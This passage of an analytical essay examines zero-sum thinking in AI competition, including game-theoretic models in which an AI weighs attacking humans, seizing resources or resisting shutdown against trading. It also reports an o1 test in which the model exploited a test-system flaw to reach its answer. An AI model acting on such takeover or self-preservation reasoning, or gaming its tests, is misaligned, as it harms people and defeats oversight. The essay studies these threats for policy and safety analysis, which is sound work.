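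They also argue from fairness that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI should share the benefits if things go well, because she would share the risk of a catastrophe. This argument has moral appeal because it doesn't depend on her bargaining power, but a powerful party could ignore it for the same reason.

### Whether a superintelligence would spare Earth

Some optimists argue that a superintelligence that didn't share human goals would still leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. It would give up only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's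 $170 billion fortune is $77, but a stranger can't expect him to give that away.

Offering to pay a superintelligence for the sunlight might not help if it could get what people offered for less elsewhere, just as Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for a cookie he could buy for less. Comparative advantage wouldn't protect people either, because the principle applies only if both parties continue to exist, and a superintelligence could replace people and use their sunlight. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers didn't always find trade with Native Americans more profitable than taking their land.

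One reply is that a superintelligence might have satiable preferences and stop after collecting a modest amount of energy. Yudkowsky answers that companies would find such a system less useful and keep building more ambitious ones. One ambitious system would be enough to use up the sunlight. This resembles Hanson's argument that the fastest colonists determine what happens at the frontier, even if most others are content to stay home.

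Yudkowsky argues that training makes AI persistent, and cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a computer program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and had it reveal the answer. The incident shows persistence at an assigned task, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy.

Yudkowsky emphasizes that the argument applies only to a superintelligence that doesn't care about people at all. If it cared even slightly, sparing Earth could be worth giving up a tiny share of its resources. He and Bostrom's team therefore agree that the difference between no concern and a little concern is crucial. But Yudkowsky believes developers don't know how to create that concern, and abundant resources in the solar system wouldn't make a superintelligence care about people.

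### Legal rights as a way to make trade possible

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AI systems that still have something to fear from people. They argue that current law pushes the two sides toward conflict. An AI system is its developer's property, so a company that finds the system's goals are wrong can shut it down or retrain it. The system then has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act before it does.

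| | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans don't attack | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides can't escape it by signing a contract not to attack, because after a successful attack the victim would have no court in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AI systems a right not to be shut down would be enough. They consider such a right roughly zero-sum, since it benefits AI systems at the expense of people, who might withdraw it later.

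"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems some rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides gain from it. In the paper's model, every exchange is worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than the 5,000 units it could have gained by attacking a peaceful opponent.

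Trade then becomes the best outcome for both sides, but attacking is still the best response to an attack, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. If the value of all future trade is R, a side should trade only if it thinks the chance that the other will also trade is above 1,000/(R − 4,000).

| Value of all future trade to each side (R) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
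| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

More trade makes peace less dependent on trust. The law could also give both sides a reason to expect peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that even parties strong enough to break the law could use it to coordinate.

### When taking beats trading

The total of 1,667 exchanges gives traders a new payoff every round but gives an attacker only a single prize. In reality, an AI that seized land, power plants and data centers could keep using them. The comparison then depends on four quantities: what those resources would earn the AI each year (L), what it gains each year by trading with people (g), its annual discount rate (r) and the expected cost of a conflict (K), including the chance of defeat. Taking is better for the AI if

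(L − g)/r > K.

The table gives illustrative values for two stages of AI development, with a discount rate of 5 percent.

| | AI near human level | AI far beyond human level |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly value of what it could seize (L) | 10 | 20 |
| Yearly gain from trade (g) | 3 | 1 |
| Extra value from taking | 140 | 380 |
| Expected cost of conflict (K) | 200 | 50 |
| Better choice for the AI | Trade | Take |

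Patience can undermine cooperation here, although it usually helps. If the first AI had a discount rate of 1 percent, the extra value from taking would rise to 700 and the AI would attack. Patience favors peace only if people contribute more through trade than the AI could earn from their resources without them.

The two sides of the debate mostly describe AI at different stages. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems with roughly human-level abilities, for which war would be risky. They accept that much stronger systems might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. But they expect trade to work across a wide range of abilities, because people could keep a comparative advantage in some tasks. Yudkowsky replies that the AI's gains from trade must also exceed what it could earn by using the land and energy that keep those people alive.

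Peace that benefits both sides in the first stage may also break down if they expect the second. Suppose people believe that an AI will be able to overpower them after 1,000 more exchanges. Trading until then would earn them 3,000 before they lost everything, while a successful attack now would earn them 5,000. The AI could promise to keep trading, but people would find that hard to believe because no court could enforce the promise by then. Rights would work better if people could also keep the AI from becoming that powerful, or use the period of trade to learn how to make it care about them.

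Sparing Earth would require an AI to give up so little that peace can be its better choice even if it has linear preferences and no concern for people. If its only options were to leave Earth its sunlight or attack, it should attack only if doing so added less than about a 1 in 2 billion chance of losing everything. But leaving people alone could also be risky, because they might build a rival AI. An AI that could disarm people safely would avoid both the risk of attacking and the risk of a rival, and would then have no selfish reason to leave them the sunlight.

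## Which way people err and what each error costs

Governments and companies often have to decide how to treat a rival before they know whether both sides could gain. They can err by treating an expanding pie as fixed or a fixed pie as expanding. Psychologists have studied the first error much more, but it isn't necessarily more common or more harmful in decisions about AI.

### Seeing conflict where interests match

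Suppose an employer and a programmer are negotiating over a start date and remote work. The table shows how many points each side would gain by getting its way completely.

| | Employer | Programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 6 | 2 |
| Remote work | 2 | 6 |

If the employer and the programmer compromise halfway on both the start date and remote work, each gets 4 points. If the employer chooses the start date and the programmer decides about remote work, each gets 6. Negotiators who assume the other side has the same priorities will miss this trade.

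*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies of negotiations that offered joint gains. Most participants initially expected the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Those who discovered the joint gains usually did so within the first few minutes, and early learners earned more than late ones. A substantial number never noticed that both sides wanted the same thing on some issues. In a companion paper, Thompson and Hastie report that negotiators also expressed the fixed-pie assumption while thinking aloud.

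*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that people often accept a deal that is worse for both sides than another available one. Some do so even when they know their interests match, so correcting a mistaken belief that interests conflict may not be enough to produce a better deal.

People also overlook the gains from ordinary trade. *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2018) reports a study in which 86 people read about 12 transactions, such as Sally paying Tony $30 for a shirt, and rated how well off each party was afterwards. For 88 percent of participants, the ratings implied that at least one transaction had not made the two parties better off in total.

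That figure makes the error look more common than it was, because each person had 12 chances to make it. The average participant rated about 3.7 of the 12 transactions this way, and more than half of those were barters. Some of these ratings seem reasonable, since two people who swap a Burger King hamburger for a McDonald's one may end up about as well off as before. But participants also thought the buyer lost in 32 percent of purchases and the seller in only 6 percent, which suggests they valued money above the things it can buy.

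*Win–Win Denial* (2021), a longer version of this research, checked whether participants had taken "better off" to mean "richer". When the researchers asked instead who had "benefited", participants thought buyers lost in 15 percent of purchases and sellers in 4 percent. The wording explained only part of the effect.

Giving a reason for each trade had a larger effect. The share of people who thought at least one trade produced no joint gain fell from 88 to about 40 percent, even when the reason was only that Sally "wanted the shirt". People apparently understand that nobody trades in order to lose, but they don't always think of it unprompted.

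Beliefs about rivals are also lopsided. In *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs*, Roberts and Davidai (2022) found that people more readily believe that others gain at their expense than that they gain at the expense of others, even though in a zero-sum contest any gain is the other side's loss. The pattern appeared in international relations, negotiations, party politics and workplaces. An American official who thinks this way would see Chinese progress in AI as a threat but American progress as harmless to China, and would be surprised when Beijing reacted to American progress.

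In their review *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, Davidai and Tepper (2023) conclude that people are more likely to see a situation as zero-sum when they feel threatened, when resources seem scarce, or when they have little opportunity to deliberate. A government that learned of a rival's sudden AI breakthrough could face all three conditions at once.

### How experience shapes the belief

Zero-sum beliefs may partly reflect what people have lived through. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked about 20,400 US residents how far they agreed with four statements. One was that if one country makes more money from trade, the other generally makes less, and the remaining three were about ethnic groups, income classes, and citizens and noncitizens. The researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, where higher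 scores mean more zero-sum thinking.

People whose families had moved up the income ladder scored lower on the index. Each step that respondents had risen above their parents on a five-point scale was associated with a score about 0.02 lower, or 0.04 lower among people with the same current income. Upward moves by grandparents and great-grandparents showed similar associations, but downward moves showed no clear association. Immigrants averaged 0.47, compared with 0.52 for people whose families had been in the country for more than three generations.

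The scale measured income relative to other families, so these are gains in rank, and a family can rise only if another falls. A family that rises may still conclude that anyone can succeed.

Younger Americans scored higher on zero-sum thinking than older ones, who grew up when the incomes of the poorer half of the population were rising faster. To separate the effects of growth and age, Chinoy and colleagues used surveys from many countries that asked people to place themselves between "people can only get rich at the expense of others" and the view that wealth can grow enough for everyone. Among 91,029 respondents, those whose countries' economies had grown faster during their first 20 years gave less zero-sum answers.

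Five extra percentage points of annual growth were associated with a zero-sum thinking score only about 0.02 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Other differences between families or countries could explain part of this correlation. If the pattern holds for AI, rapid growth would weaken zero-sum thinking only slowly, and perhaps not at all among people whose own incomes did not rise.

Zero-sum beliefs can also be accurate. Chinoy and his co-authors found stronger zero-sum beliefs among people who reported that their ancestors had been enslaved, and slavery enriched some people by taking from others. *Zero-Sum Environments, the Evolution of Effort-Suppressing Beliefs, and Economic Development* (Bergeron, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) argues that where interactions really are zero-sum, beliefs that discourage effort, such as the belief that success is mostly luck, can leave people materially better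 off though less happy. Such beliefs could do harm if they outlast the conditions that produced them.

### Why rational people may reject a good policy

A person can reject a beneficial policy without any bias. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) gives the example of three voters, Ann, Bella and Carol, deciding on a reform by majority vote. Two would gain 2 each and the third would lose 3, and each is equally likely to be the loser. On average, a voter gains 1/3, so all three would vote yes if they knew nothing more.

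Now suppose each voter has a small chance of privately learning whether she will gain. Ann has learned nothing and expects other uninformed voters to vote no. Her vote matters only if Bella and Carol disagree. In that case, whoever voted yes must have learned that she is a winner. The other probably knows no more than Ann does, so each of them has about an even chance of being the second winner. Ann's expected payoff from the reform is now

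0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5.

Each uninformed voter therefore votes no, so the reform fails even if nobody has learned anything. Voting no remains the better choice for them as long as each voter's chance of learning the truth is below one in three.

The same election has another equilibrium, in which uninformed voters vote yes and the reform passes, so the outcome depends on how voters expect one another to vote. In the general model, private information about how many people will gain can't cause this failure, but information about who will gain first can. Reforms are more vulnerable to it when the losers lose a lot compared with what the winners gain.

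A similar suspicion could affect agreements on AI. If the leading developer supports a speed limit, its competitors may infer that it has found a way to benefit, leaving less for them. Washington and Beijing each treated Amodei's September proposal as a gain for the other side, a reaction that could reflect reasonable inference as well as prejudice. But unlike the voters in the model, companies and governments can change the terms of a deal or ask for compensation.

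### Seeing shared gains where interests conflict

Some experiments have tested for the opposite error. In *Avoiding the Agreement Trap*, people negotiated a property sale in which the two sides' interests were so far apart that both would have done best to walk away. Some still agreed to deals that were worse than their alternatives. Teams of two or three were significantly more likely than individuals to end the talks without an agreement. *The agreement bias in negotiation*, an earlier version of the research, found that adding one teammate was enough to produce this effect and that faulty judgment partly explained the bad deals.

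An experiment can detect only the errors its design allows. Johnson and his co-authors described purchases that both parties had chosen to make, so any mistake about the total was likely to look like zero-sum thinking. In the property negotiation, every agreement was a mistake, so the only possible error there was to agree. Neither kind of experiment shows which error people make more often outside the laboratory.

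The lopsided beliefs that Roberts and Davidai found can contribute to both errors. Seeing others' gains as their own loss may lead people to look for conflict where there is little, and overlooking the harm in their own gains may lead them to see mutual benefit where there is none. Statements like Nvidia's overstated claim that its foreign sales took nothing from American customers deserve caution. The company had a financial reason to make the claim, whether or not its executives believed it.

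### Comparing the costs

A decision-maker should consider how bad each error would be as well as how likely it is. Let p be the probability that the pie is fixed, a the cost of competing when the pie could have grown, and b the cost of cooperating when it was fixed. The expected cost is

- (1 − p)a for competing
- pb for cooperating.

Competing is therefore better only when p is above

a/(a + b).

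The table gives this threshold for three decisions, with costs chosen for illustration.

| Decision | a | b | Compete if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell a rival the most advanced chips | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Whether to share the results of failed safety tests | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Whether to pause a dangerous project jointly | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Two officials who think there is a 40 percent chance the pie is fixed should refuse to sell the chips but share the test results. Neither choice shows that they are generally hawkish or trusting.

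The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm from competing wrongly (a) and the harm from wrongly failing to compete (b). Someone who says that losing an AI race would be a disaster has described b but not a. If b is 99 and a is 1, competing is better whenever the chance of a fixed pie exceeds 1 percent. If competing wrongly could also cause a disaster, so that a is 99 as well, the threshold returns to 50 percent. Someone who considers only one of the possible disasters will favor the same policy on almost any evidence.

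The same mistake can also hurt one party more than another. Suppose a company would lose 1 in profit by wrongly refusing a sale to a foreign buyer, but only 0.1 by selling to a buyer that later became a threat. The company should sell unless it thinks the chance of a fixed pie is above 91 percent. If its country would lose 1 from wrongly refusing the sale and 4 from wrongly allowing it, the government should refuse once the chance exceeds 20 percent. When the chance is between 20 and 91 percent, the two could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the sale. A defense contractor has the reverse incentive, because it can profit from a rivalry that its country would be better off without.

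The rule works best for a narrow question, such as whether to share a particular safety test. A decision about "relations with China" involves some contests that are fixed and some that are not, and a single p would hide the differences. The rule also takes p as given, although a rival may respond to how it is treated in ways that change p.

### When a zero-sum rule does better

People who wrongly believe that they are in a zero-sum game don't always do worse. Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare players who use the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst result, with players who choose Nash equilibrium strategies. In one of their games, the payoffs rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

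| | Player 2 chooses x | Player 2 chooses y | Player 2 chooses z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses x | 1, 1 | 2, 9 | 7, 8 |
| Player 1 chooses y | 9, 2 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Player 1 chooses z | 8, 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 6 |

The worst payoffs from x, y and z are 1, 3 and 4, so two maximin players choose z and get 6 each. If players can't randomize, the only equilibrium is for both to choose y and get 5 each. Maximin players do better because neither tries to take advantage of the other. A player who knew the other would choose z could switch to x and get 7, but the maximin player would then get 8.

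In another of their games, where players can randomize, two maximin players get 6.125 each and two equilibrium players get 5.75 each. When the two types meet, the maximin player gets 5.75 and the equilibrium player gets 5.625. Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that competition need not eliminate zero-sum thinkers, although economists have often assumed that it will eliminate people who use the wrong decision rule. They also prove that games favoring maximin still favor it when the payoffs change slightly.

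They don't show that zero-sum thinking is usually better. Across all symmetric games of the kind in the table, neither rule does better on balance. If each player has only two choices, as in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, mutual maximin is never better for both players than every equilibrium. Most simple models of the AI race are games of this kind.

The maximin rule can perform very badly in such a race. In the earlier choice between racing and pausing, the first side to build superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of losing control, and the resulting disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If winning is worth 1, the worst expected result is −8.1 for racing and −8.2 for pausing. Two sides that follow the rule therefore both race and get −8.1 each, although they would get 0 if both paused.

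The advantages of maximin in these games are also no evidence that a government would benefit from wanting its rival to fail. Players who use maximin try to protect themselves and don't care how the other player does.

### Beliefs that help make themselves true

A mistaken belief about a rival can cause the behavior that seems to confirm it. Suppose two countries are in a stag hunt in which each will pause if it is at least 63 percent confident that the other will. If each puts the chance at 70 percent, both pause. If speeches about winning the race lower both estimates to 60 percent, both race, and each sees the other's racing as proof that the speeches were right.

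People may start out too suspicious. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) reports 12 studies in which a total of 2,615 participants tended to overestimate how zero-sum other people's beliefs were. According to UBC Psychology's *New research*, Patricia Andrews Fearon and Friedrich Götz found in data from more than 10,000 people in six countries that a zero-sum mindset stifles cooperation even when everyone would benefit from it. If officials are like the people in these studies, two governments could each be willing to pause but think the other is not.

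Experience may not correct a mistaken fixed-pie assumption. The negotiators in Thompson and Hastie's studies could learn about each other's interests as they talked, but countries that are already racing never see how their rivals would have responded to a pause.

Something like this may have happened between Washington and Beijing. Fear of a Chinese victory helped motivate the American chip controls. Those controls may have strengthened China's chip industry, which American officials can now cite as evidence of a race. Werner describes a similar loop in warning about how American talk of subjugation sounds in Beijing.

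One objection is that rhetoric follows real interests. The United States and China were military rivals long before either had advanced AI, and their leaders may talk about a race because there is one. China might also have built its own chip industry even without the American controls.

This objection matters more in some games than in others. A speech that changes only expectations has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it can decide whether both countries race or both pause. Rhetoric can also change the countries' interests. For example, a compromise will do more political damage to a president who has promised voters a victory.

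Events in 2026 suggest that leaders' words are a poor guide to their policies. Trump talked about winning but agreed to a safety channel, and Xi stressed cooperation a month before China proposed new controls on AI exports. Each government could have good reason to give more weight to the other's actions than to its speeches. In the experimental race described earlier, players were much more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival did, but the researchers didn't test whether talk had the same effect.

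A better test would be to check whether the rival's spending or safety rules change after shifts in rhetoric that have little to do with the technology, such as those in an election campaign. Without such evidence, it is hard to tell how much of the race the rhetoric causes rather than merely describes.

### Choices that work tolerably under either view

A government that is unsure whether the pie is fixed may do better with a cautious policy than with full competition or full cooperation. If caution costs c whichever view is right, it is better than both alternatives when p is between c/b and 1 − c/a. For example, if a and b are both 4 and c is 1, caution is the best of the three for any p between 25 and 75 percent. If c is 2 or more, there is no such range, so hedging makes sense only when its cost is small compared with that of the errors it prevents.

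| Choice | If the pie is fixed | If the pie can grow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Can reveal cheating before it does much damage | Makes it easier to trust a willing partner | Inspectors may miss things or learn secrets |
| Reversible steps | Limit the loss from a hostile partner | Allow cooperation to expand | Nobody can take back knowledge once they have shared it |
| Conditional commitments | Release a country if its rival doesn't comply | Give each side a reason to comply | A false alarm can end the agreement |

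Verification is worth doing when it could change the decision. Suppose a government loses 1 unit if it competes when the pie can expand and 4 units if it cooperates when the pie is fixed, and the chance of a fixed pie is 30 percent. Without further evidence, it should compete, with an expected loss of 0.7. An inspection that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time lowers the expected loss to 0.38, so it is worth up to 0.32 units.

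The same inspection would be worthless if cooperating wrongly meant a loss of 40. The government should then cooperate only if the chance that the pie was fixed were below about 2.4 percent, and even a reassuring result would leave that chance at about 10 percent. The agreements with the highest stakes therefore need much more accurate inspection than ordinary ones.

Reversible steps reduce the loss from being wrong. Suppose a government loses 1 unit by refusing an agreement when the pie can expand, and 4 units by signing when the pie is fixed. It should then sign a complete agreement only if the chance of a fixed pie is below 20 percent. If it can try a tenth of the agreement first, and a hostile partner would reveal itself at that stage, the possible loss from signing falls from 4 to 0.4, and the trial is worthwhile as long as the chance of a fixed pie is below about 71 percent. A patient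 cheater could behave well during the trial and wait for a larger opportunity, so later steps should also be small enough that a cheater would gain little from any single betrayal.

Some exchanges are easier to reverse than others. A company that rents computing power to a foreign customer can end the contract, though the customer can keep any model it has already trained. A company that sells chips usually can't get them back. Publishing a model's weights is even harder to undo, because anyone may have made a copy.

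Conditional commitments let a country cooperate without relying on its rival's good intentions. But if two developers each promise to slow down only after the other has, both can keep their promises forever without slowing down. Promising to slow down on a set date, provided the other does too, requires both to act at once. Amodei's plan partly avoids the problem of each side waiting for the other, because Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whether or not its competitors did.

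Such commitments also have to allow for mistakes. Suppose each of two countries has a 5 percent chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. If a single false alarm ends the agreement, the agreement has about a 36 percent chance of lasting ten years. Requiring a second inspection before either side retaliates would make it last longer but give a real cheater more time. That delay matters little for a limit on data centers, which take years to build, but it could be decisive if a few weeks of secret research were enough to gain a lasting lead.
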